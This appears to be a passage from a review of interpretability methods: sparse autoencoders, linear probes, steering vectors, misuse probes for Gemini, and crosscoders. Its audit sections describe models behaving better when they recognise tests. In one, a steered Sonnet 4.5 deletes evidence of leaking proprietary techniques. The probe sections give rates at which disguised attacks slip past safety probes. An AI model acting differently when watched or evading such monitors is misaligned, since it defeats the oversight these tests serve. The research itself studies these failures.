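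Some of this mess has a known cause. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that detect a word's first letter, a property with a known right answer. Sometimes the SAE had split the concept between features. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B had a feature for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". This feature splitting is fairly harmless, because a researcher can find both features and use them together.

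Absorption is a worse problem. In another SAE, a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S didn't fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear probe recognised its first letter. This happens because the sparsity penalty favours using fewer active features. A clean description of "short" needs two, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. But since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can build the S direction into the "short" feature and keep the S feature off for that word. The reconstruction is just as good, with one active feature instead of two.

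The measurements fit this explanation. The "short" feature was about a fifth as well aligned with the S direction as the main S feature, but it was about five times as active on that word, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Once the researchers removed the S component, ablating the "short" feature had little effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features. When the four fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one could fire only if another did, absorption appeared, and the team proved that it lowers the training loss in this setting. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. A feature that seems to track deception could fail to fire on some kinds of deception for the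 same reason.

Many researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find the model's basic concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. If the smaller SAE's reconstruction improved, it had been missing that feature's information, and if it got worse, the feature duplicated something already there. Many features fell into each group, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete.

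The larger SAEs had a different problem, as some of their features combined simpler concepts. When the team trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, an "Einstein" feature split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Sparsity is again a reason. Suppose a network represents objects in three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. Training therefore favours the nine combinations over the six simpler concepts. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether basic units exist, and advised researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

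The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in these weights. They matched each pair's features one to one and counted a match as shared if the two features pointed in similar directions. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the two runs shared only 30% of their features. Many of the unshared features had good explanations, so any single run misses concepts that another run would find. An older SAE design was more consistent between runs.

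Later work found more agreement between runs than the 30% suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The other features have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare surface patterns. They also seem to reflect the same small regions of activation space, which each run divides up differently. This agreement doesn't help someone who wants to treat each feature as a unit the model uses.

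### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues had no true features to compare SAE features against, so they looked for a task that someone could describe without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that if SAEs were a real step towards understanding a model's goals or detecting deception, SAEs should already make something possible that was hard before. They also wanted a strong baseline and a task where SAEs might have an advantage.

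The team chose the task of detecting whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The baseline was a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples how to weight all the numbers in an activation. Such a probe can pick up on coincidences in its training data. The team expected a probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE features to pick up on fewer of them, and so to work better on new kinds of prompt.

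The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks, wordings designed to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. They also put harmful-looking text inside innocent instructions, such as a request to count the words in the text. The label depended on what the user wanted, so a harmful request counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked.

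The training set had 4,046 examples and the validation set had 1,014. Another 3,850 examples tested the probes out of distribution, on kinds of prompt they had not trained on. These examples came from other datasets, including one of innocent prompts that sound toxic. They used two jailbreaks absent from training and new innocent instructions, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals. The model was the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and probes worked most reliably at layer 20.

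The team scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 out of distribution.

No single SAE feature did as well as the linear probe, even on the training set. The team then trained k-sparse probes, which combine k features, with k from 2 to 50. Five or more features closed most of the gap, and about 20 were enough to fit the training data. These probes were nearly perfect on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse than the linear probe out of distribution, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

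One possible explanation is that k features are too few. To check this, the team trained linear probes on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activation, which uses every active feature. If the SAE had kept everything relevant to harmful intent, these probes should have performed as well as probes trained on the original activations. The table shows how much worse they performed.

| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Out of distribution |
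|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss is negligible on familiar prompts but substantial on unfamiliar ones. The part of the activation that the SAE leaves out therefore contains information that helps a probe generalise.

The team worried that its test had put SAEs at a disadvantage, because it had trained the original ones without examples of the model's own chat replies, and harmful intent is closely tied to chat. So it trained new SAEs on chats alone and also fine-tuned the original ones on chats. Both methods helped by about the same amount, and several variations made no clear difference. Fine-tuning closed only about half the gap between the sparse probes and the linear probe.

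SAEs did help to clean the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts was a feature for question marks. The harmless prompts, from Alpaca, included questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. This made the linear probe look better than it otherwise would have, because the probe might well have relied on the same cues. Smith and colleagues acknowledged this, but thought they could probably have found the cues without SAEs given more time.

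The DeepMind researchers could not say exactly why the SAE probes failed. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts. If it is, the SAE might have learned those concepts badly or missed some of them. The dictionary might also represent misleading cues as neatly as real ones, in which case making a probe sparse would not favor the real ones.

### Probing, unlearning and steering

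Smith and colleagues said they found this one experiment, on one concept, disheartening but not enough on its own to change the team's plans. They also cited negative results on other tasks. Members of the DeepMind team had co-written some of the studies that reported these results, namely the ones on probing and unlearning described below. The steering study came from a group based mainly at Stanford.

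In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification datasets, for tasks ranging from spotting front-page headlines to judging grammar. For each dataset, they picked whichever of five ordinary methods did best on validation data, then tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the test score. With plentiful data, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also gave no meaningful overall advantage when examples were few or classes were unbalanced. In a direct comparison, they failed to beat logistic regression when the researchers deliberately corrupted the labels.

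One feature in this study detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test prompts into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature did not fire on the French phrase at all. The feature's label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limitation.

Kantamneni and colleagues also show that the measured advantage of SAE probes depends heavily on the baseline. When both used only the last token of each prompt, SAE probes beat the baseline on 2.2% of datasets. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest value over the whole prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the win rate rose to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. Once the baseline could also use the whole prompt, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

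SAE features found errors in a standard grammar dataset, where three language models voting together disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. Logistic regression revealed the same problem, but a single SAE feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons from two small Gemma models. They started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions and kept only those that a model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the options, which left 172 for the older model.

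Setting a relevant feature to zero had no effect, so the researchers had to force it to a negative value whenever it fired. When they set one feature for evolution and natural selection to around −18 to −20, the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one on a sample question, with little effect on ordinary text. Removing more topics required more features, and the side effects grew. The researchers compared this method with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which fine-tunes the model to disrupt its activations on the unwanted topic. At similar levels of forgetting, the sparse autoencoder method did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects, though it seemed to do less damage to the prediction of ordinary text.

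It is unclear how much knowledge either method removed. After RMU, the older model answered "A" to 62% of the questions. In that model, the SAE method also worked about as well when the researchers pushed along random features instead of the biology ones, which suggests that it was partly disrupting the model. In the newer model, the choice of feature did matter. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, a reply from March 2025, argues for a conditional version of the intervention. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) uses contrastive SAEs to work on the same problem.

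*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether each method could steer a model to include a given concept in its replies, and whether it could detect the concept in text. The concepts came from the labels of Gemma Scope features, 500 for each of four model layers. For steering, a language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

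| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | not applicable | 0.914 |

Difference in means is a very simple method that subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat SAEs at both tasks. Even counting words detected concepts much better than an SAE feature chosen by its label.

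The table also suggests that the labels were much of the problem. Another language model had written them, and they tended to describe particular words instead of broader ideas. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the feature, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Steering did not improve, so bad labels can't be the whole problem, unless a feature that detects a concept well is often the wrong one to steer with.

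### Does probing test the features?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disagreed with the team about what its experiment had tested. Marks thought that even if an SAE perfectly decomposed a model's activations into concepts people understand, a probe restricted to a few of those concepts might not generalise much better than an ordinary linear probe. In that case, the experiment would have tested a general claim about interpretability, that classifiers do better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. Marks saw no strong reason to expect interpretability to help with this task.

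Nanda replied that the team had changed its mind for reasons beyond the probing results. Several attempts at practical tasks had failed, SAEs had a growing list of defects, and the few successes were niche or exploratory. Nanda argued that it should not be so hard to find uses for SAEs if they were as good as people had hoped. Nanda would also have been content with SAE probes that performed nearly as well as the linear probe. A large gap suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concept, or that the model had no concept of harmful intent.

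Marks has the stronger argument about sparse probes. Smith and colleagues wrote that they had become less sure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data, and Kantamneni and colleagues made a similar concession. But the objection doesn't explain the result of the reconstruction test, which put no limit on the number of features. The probe still lost performance on unfamiliar prompts, which is fairly direct evidence that the SAE had discarded something useful. The work on absorption, which involved no practical task, also counts against SAEs when they are judged by what they are meant to do.

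A reader of Smith and colleagues' post raised a related difficulty. The experiment used a human definition of harmful intent, but the model might use a slightly different concept, and an SAE that found the model's version would score lower as a result. The reader suggested predicting the model's behavior instead, such as whether it would refuse. A linear probe could presumably learn that too, but at least the target would come from the model rather than from a human definition.

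Marks proposed a different kind of test, in which a person reads the features and decides which ones a classifier may use. Marks and co-authors had earlier used this method to stop a classifier from using gender to predict people's professions. The method needs no labelled examples that separate gender from profession, and such examples may not exist for the behaviours that worry safety researchers. It later turned out that deleting gendered words also worked well on that task. Marks accepted that this made the result less impressive, and that when methods unrelated to interpretability perform best, researchers should lower their opinion of the whole field, not just of SAEs.

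### What the team gave up

Smith and colleagues deprioritised fundamental SAE research (work on understanding and improving SAEs) "for the moment". They gave up the hope that a little more work would make SAEs a general solution to reading models. Since that hope had justified much of the effort, they suspected that the field had over-invested in SAEs. They also thought that transcoders and other relatives of the SAE were unlikely to transform the field soon and might never do so.

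The DeepMind team kept using SAEs and did not tell others to stop. They expected SAEs to stay useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, where the researcher doesn't yet know what to look for and so can't train a probe. They wanted further SAE research to concentrate on known defects instead of small gains in reconstruction, and said they might return to this research if someone made real progress. The same post included a new training penalty that removes features that fire too often. The team's next subjects included comparing models before and after training, studying models trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length.

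Apollo Research, a safety organisation, also found that linear probes beat SAE probes, when it tested them at detecting deception. Other researchers drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the post, had become more doubtful about interpretability generally and moved towards evaluations and other work on model internals. Anthropic kept building on learned features. Tom McGrath, who later co-wrote the review of circuit tracing with Lindsey and Nanda, remained enthusiastic about unsupervised methods because only they can reveal something nobody thought to look for.

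These positions differ less than they appear to, because Anthropic's circuit diagrams, with their error nodes and checks on the original model, don't depend on a complete or unique dictionary. One commenter on the DeepMind post liked the circuit papers for this reason, and described SAEs as something like a clustering algorithm, good for a first look at the data but prone to odd omissions. Someone who already has a hypothesis will usually do better with a supervised method.

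In December 2025, nine months after the announcement, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes cross-layer transcoders and tools for the chat versions. To produce it, the company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. The company believed it was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab.

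That is a lot of computing for a method the team had deprioritised, but it is consistent with the earlier decision because the release mainly gives other researchers tools built with existing techniques. One of these techniques was Matryoshka training, which Smith and colleagues had singled out as a promising response to absorption. It trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation on its own, which keeps narrower features from taking over part of what the broad ones should represent. Google DeepMind says this fixes certain flaws in the first Gemma Scope. In the announcement, it suggests using the new SAEs to study jailbreaks and invented answers, but doesn't compare them with probes or prompting.

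Earlier improvements in SAE design had not clearly helped on practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, including Matryoshka SAEs. The newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Better labels have helped more. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, returned to AxBench with the older Gemma Scope SAEs. They matched features to the tags that users had put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums, rather than asking a language model what each feature meant. They kept the 50 best matches per forum and tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. For several forums, SAE steering scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark. Prompting still scored higher, and it also improved with the simpler labels.

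This partly corrects the 2025 result. Wu and colleagues started from a list of concepts and tested whether each method could produce them. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the features with the clearest labels, so they showed that an SAE contains some features that steer well, but not that it has one for every concept a user might need. They don't recommend feature steering for products because they regard it as controlled damage to the model. They think its value is in research, for checking that a feature's label is right.

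## Linear probes and steering vectors

The linear probe that beat SAE features at detecting harmful requests comes from a different approach to studying model internals. The researcher starts with a concept, such as honesty, and looks for it in the activations, without first listing the model's parts. This takes little more than some texts that involve the concept and some that don't. If a direction in the activations separates the two sets, the researcher can use it as a probe to detect the concept in new text, or as a steering vector to strengthen or weaken the concept while the model runs.

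In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) argued for this "top-down" approach. They drew on a contrast in neuroscience, where some researchers explain thought through connections between individual neurons and others through patterns of activity across large populations. Mechanistic interpretability takes the first approach to networks, but Zou and colleagues preferred the second. They doubted that circuits could fully explain a network even in principle, partly because models still work surprisingly well with an entire layer removed.

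To find a direction for truthfulness, "Representation Engineering" put each example into a prompt that asked how truthful it was and recorded the activation at the last token. It then took differences between pairs of activations and used the main axis of variation among them as the direction. Between 5 and 128 examples were usually enough. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat averaged 32.3% when the answer with the highest probability was chosen. Choosing the answer that scored highest along the truthfulness direction gave 57 to 61%, depending on the examples.

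Zou and colleagues concluded that the models often knew the right answer but gave a different one, and called this dishonesty. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, which shows that a researcher can read correctness from the activations, but not that the model uses that information when it answers.

### From examples to a direction

A logistic probe estimates the probability that an activation x contains the concept:

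p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weights w and the offset b come from labelled examples, with y = 1 if the concept is present and y = 0 if it is absent. Training chooses the values that minimise

L = −Σ_i [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)]

The difference-of-means direction, which beat SAEs in AxBench, needs no training. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations with and without the concept, it is

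d = μ₊ − μ₋

To steer, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activation as the model runs:

x′ = x + αd

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α weakens it.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two prompts without the concept give (0, 1) and (2, 3), and the same prompts with the concept added give (2, 1) and (4, 3). The means are (1, 2) and (3, 2), so their difference is d = (2, 0). Adding the concept raises the first number by 2 and doesn't change the second. But the first number can't separate the groups by itself, because it equals 2 in one prompt from each group. A logistic probe can separate them by using the second number as well. With w = (2, −2) and b = 0, both prompts with the concept score 2, which gives a probability of 0.88, and both prompts without it score −2, which gives 0.12.

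Steering with α = −1 turns (4, 3) into (2, 3), the activation for the same prompt without the concept. Subtracting the probe's weights instead gives (2, 5). The probe assigns the concept a probability of less than 1% there, but no prompt in the example produces this activation, so its effect on the model is unpredictable. A good direction for detecting a concept can therefore be a bad one for steering, as Zou and colleagues also warned.

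The strength of the push also matters, because a weak one has no visible effect and a strong one makes the model's text incoherent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of six open models, scales its steering direction by the average size of the activations at the layer, so that the same strength setting α gives a comparable push in different models.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

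Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes how researchers used steering to check the company's safety tests before the model's release in September 2025. During training, the model had increasingly said that it was being tested. Models that say this rarely misbehave, so good test results might be weak evidence of how it would behave in real use.

The main experiment used 100 honeypots, invented scenarios that give the model a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, but it remarked that the situation seemed artificial more than 80% of the time. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of them.

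The researchers prepared 14 vectors that might represent awareness of being tested. Four came from pairs of short prompts. For one, they subtracted the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario" from the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario". The other ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The researchers then suppressed one vector at a time, at every token, and ran the honeypots again.

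Suppressing any of the vectors made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often. Some also raised the rate of misaligned actions, to at most 8 to 9%, while most left it at zero or between 1 and 5%. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features with vectors of the same length. This reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions, so changing the activations in an arbitrary direction doesn't explain the result.

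In one scenario, company emails reveal that the model has been sharing proprietary techniques with students, and that a maintenance window would let it delete the evidence without being logged. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 refused emphatically and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a vector that contrasted testing with ordinary conversation, the model did its routine work and then deleted the evidence. This suggests that awareness of a test can affect the model even when it doesn't mention the test. However, the steered model didn't discuss whether it should delete the evidence, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may simply have impaired its reasoning.

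*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, describes this as a broken test that interpretability researchers fixed. In its account, the tests had been measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment, and steering revealed misalignment at a rate of roughly 8%. The system card supports a weaker claim. The 8% is close to the highest result from 14 vectors, at strengths the researchers had tuned to make effects visible, on scenarios much like some in the model's training. It isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves when nobody is testing it. The effect also depended heavily on the test:

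| Test | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

Sonnet 4.5 did better than Sonnet 4 even under the most effective steering, so recognising tests probably explains only part of its improvement. An earlier version from the same training run reacted more strongly to steering and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. Anthropic takes this as a sign that later training also improved the model's behaviour in ways unrelated to tests.

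Anthropic also checked whether the features affect the model's behaviour without steering. If they normally restrain bad behaviour, they should be more active when the model behaves well. The researchers took 1,000 responses from the earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the remaining responses, four of the SAE features predicted good behaviour weakly, but better than chance.

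SAE features did not clearly outperform the vectors from prompt pairs. In a separate set of longer audits, the "fake or suspicious content" SAE feature and the vector from the fictional-versus-real prompt pair both stood out for increasing several types of bad behaviour. Nanda's team counts this against SAEs, because the field had put so much work into them and a prompt pair takes only two sentences. But the comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic gave all the SAE vectors the same length and did not do this for the prompt pairs. The SAE had also helped to start the investigation, by showing that features for fake and fictional content became more active on these tests during training. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be useful for this kind of exploration.

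### Later tests of the method

The audit's results can't be checked against a right answer, because nobody knows how Sonnet 4.5 behaves when it is sure a situation is real. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) built a case where the right answer is known. They trained a model to write type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, more often in tests than in deployment. When they steered it with a vector taken from the model before this training, it behaved in tests as it did in deployment. This is good evidence that the method can work, although a coding habit is much simpler than a disposition to destroy evidence.

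Results on other models are mixed. Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5, and *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that steering reduced talk of tests but had little effect on misalignment. Unlike Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 had not been trained on honeypot-like prompts, and Hua guesses that its good behaviour depended less on recognising tests. When Anthropic ran the experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, suppressing test awareness increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in other recent models. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* found that the effect of test awareness in open models varies in both size and direction.

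Anthropic also couldn't rule out that the vectors combine awareness of tests with something about good behaviour, in which case suppressing them would directly cause misbehaviour. It thought this unlikely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* gives some reason to worry. It tried four steering strategies from Claude system cards on the open model Kimi-K2.5. Only the contrast between fiction and reality carried over, and it changed harmfulness along with awareness. A new vector could raise or lower awareness, but it reduced harm at every strength. If awareness alone were keeping the model well behaved, lowering it should have increased harm.

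Random controls may not be reliable either. The news site gentic.news describes a replication on the open model GLM-5 in which a vector about an irrelevant topic, such as shelf placement, could change blackmail rates as much as one about evaluations. Anthropic's random vectors did not have this problem on the honeypots, but other researchers can't assume the same of their own.

### Detecting misuse of Gemini

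Google uses probes to catch users who want help with cyberattacks. A second language model could read every prompt, but that might double the cost. A probe is far cheaper because it uses activations the model has already computed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how they used Gemini 2.5 Flash to develop probes that were good enough for this job.

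Their simplest probe scores every token and takes the average:

f = (1/n) Σ_j w · x_j

A probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden in code from software repositories, in prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. A short attack barely changes the average of so many scores. If a 100-token attack scores 10 per token and the other 999,900 tokens score −1, the average is still about −1. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 88% of the attacks.

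Kramár and colleagues first replaced the average with a maximum. In their MultiMax probe, a small neural network transforms each activation x_j into y_j, and each of several heads h keeps only its highest-scoring token:

f = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

When a probe scores a prompt by its highest-scoring token, length no longer dilutes the signal from an attack, but a harmless prompt of a million tokens has a million chances to produce one high score. As a compromise, the probe selected for further experiments computes a weighted average of the scores in every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average, so a single odd token matters less.

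| Classifier | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 0.4% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Ten-token averages (selected) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
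| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The weighted error covers nine sets of prompts and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. Another solution came from AlphaEvolve, an automated search system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best versions. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at ones similar to MultiMax on its own.

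In the paper's main results, the best probes come close to Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, but both models have a lower weighted error than any probe (2.21% for Pro). These results don't fully support the paper's claim that probes beat language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. If the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain 8% or so to Flash, the error is lower than with either method alone. The paper also reports that a combination can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The saving is clear, although the error bars are wide enough to leave the exact ranking uncertain.

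Disguised attacks remain a serious weakness. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story, and 26% of attacks that built up over several turns. The new designs fixed the length problem but did not make the probes robust to attackers who adapt. Even so, the work informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

### What a probe leaves unknown

A successful probe shows that an activation contains some information in an easily readable form. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* gives the example of a probe that detects negative sentiment in a film review, and points out that the model may not use this information at all. *Much Easier Said Than Done* reports that linear probes rank highly selective units as the most important in a network, but that ablating these units does little damage, and sometimes none.

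As with circuits, only an intervention can show whether a direction causes a behaviour. Zou and colleagues recommended changing the direction, removing it, and restoring it after removal to see whether it is enough to bring the behaviour back. The Sonnet 4.5 audit suppressed its vectors, so it has a kind of causal evidence that the Gemini probes lack.

The question is harder to answer with a more powerful probe, because a probe that contains its own neural network can work out a concept that the model never represents as such. *Linear vs non linear probes for interpretability* argues that such a probe's success is weaker evidence about the model and reveals more about the probe itself. The better Gemini probes contain such a network, which is sensible for catching attackers but makes them a worse guide to how Gemini represents an attack.

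Steering can show that a direction affects behaviour without showing which components produce it or how later layers respond. Anthropic says it does not understand the mechanism in Sonnet 4.5. It suspects that recognising a test merely makes the model's ethical principles more salient, and it found no sign of strategic deception. Steering alone can't distinguish between these two explanations, which have very different implications for safety. Anthropic suggests using circuit-finding methods to investigate the mechanism, so the top-down approach may still need the older, circuit-based one.

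A direction's label can also be wrong, because the direction picks up everything that differs between the two sets of examples. In *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, a difference-of-means direction separated tests from deployment with an AUROC of about 0.99 on new questions worded like the examples used to find it. With new wording and matched formatting, the AUROC fell to about 0.81. Random directions and simple cues such as prompt length reached about 0.64, so the direction did capture a real difference between tests and deployment, but much of its original score came from the format.

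### Whether a classifier counts as interpretability

A probe that flags cyberattacks could work just as well if nobody knew what it responds to. Kramár and colleagues judge theirs like any other classifier, by error rates and cost. On one view, such a probe is just machine learning with unusual inputs, not interpretability, which is supposed to produce understanding.

Nanda's team largely accepts the argument. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* distinguishes whether a method uses a model's internals from whether it aims at understanding. It classifies even the Sonnet 4.5 steering as using internals without aiming at understanding, since the purpose was to control the model. But it holds that whether such work is called interpretability doesn't matter much. The team used to do only work that met both conditions. It now accepts work that meets either one, because people trained in interpretability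 are well placed to do it and the results are useful for safety.

That seems right for the Gemini probes. The Sonnet 4.5 audit is harder to classify, because Anthropic used steering to support a claim about why the model behaves well in tests, and that claim is only as reliable as the interpretation of the vectors. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* makes a related point about deception probes, arguing that these tools only postpone the work of understanding the model until someone has to validate them. For cyberattack probes, that work is modest because security experts can label the prompts. To validate a deception probe, researchers need examples in which they know the model was trying to deceive, and they may not be able to determine that from its outputs alone.

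## Comparing a model before and after training

Researchers have to choose a concept before they can build a probe or a steering vector, so these tools don't help when training has given a model a habit nobody thought to look for. Model diffing instead compares two versions of a model, usually from before and after fine-tuning (extra training on a smaller set of examples), to find what differs. The name comes from software, where programmers review only the lines that changed since the last version. According to *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's Clarity team described the problem in 2018.

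Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, known as diffing, became more attractive once full explanations looked out of reach. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computing power than the original training, so it should change the model much less. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could make diffing easier than analysing a whole model. The two versions share most of their machinery for things like grammar and facts, so only the differences need explaining. Those differences also matter a lot for safety, because problems such as flattering the user often arise during fine-tuning. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) adds that ordinary safety tests can only cover risks their writers have already thought of.

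### One set of features for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, which for this purpose is an SAE trained on two models at once. It reads the activations that both models produce for the same text and converts them into a single list of feature activations. Each feature has two decoder vectors, one for each model, and the crosscoder uses them to rebuild each model's activation from the shared list. Training minimises

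L = Σ_m ‖x(m) − x̂(m)‖² + λ Σ_i f_i (‖d_i(A)‖ + ‖d_i(B)‖)

Here x(m) is the activation of model m, x̂(m) is its reconstruction, f_i is how strongly feature i is active, and d_i(A) and d_i(B) are that feature's decoder vectors in models A and B. The second term is the sparsity penalty.

The penalty adds the two lengths separately, which pushes training to drop vectors that contribute little and so makes some features specific to one model. Suppose a feature's vector has length 1 in model A and 0.1 in model B. The sum is 1.1, so keeping the short vector raises the penalty by 10%. If the penalty treated the two as one long vector, the length would be √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, and keeping the short vector would raise the penalty by only about 0.5%.

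Researchers can then classify features by comparing the lengths. Minder and colleagues use

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

for a base model and the chat model made from it. A value of 1 means that only the chat model has a vector for the feature, 0 means that only the base model does, and 0.5 means that the vectors are equally long. Lengths of 1 and 0.5 give 0.75.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Some of the model-specific features made sense, such as base-model features for conversations in which an assistant behaves in ways Claude is trained not to. But the team could not readily interpret most of the model-specific features and presented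 the work as preliminary.

### When a shared feature looks new

Minder and colleagues found two ways in which the penalty can make a feature look specific to the chat model when the base model has it too. In one, which they call complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces the feature's base vector to zero. Suppose a feature has activation 1, λ is 0.4, and the feature should contribute 1 to the chat model's activation and 0.15 to the base model's. For each model, the loss is the squared error plus 0.4 times the vector's length, and it is lowest when the length is 0.2 below the true contribution. The chat vector therefore gets length 0.8. Subtracting 0.2 from the base model's 0.15 would give a negative length, so training sets the base vector to zero. The concept is still in the base model, but in the part of the activation that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

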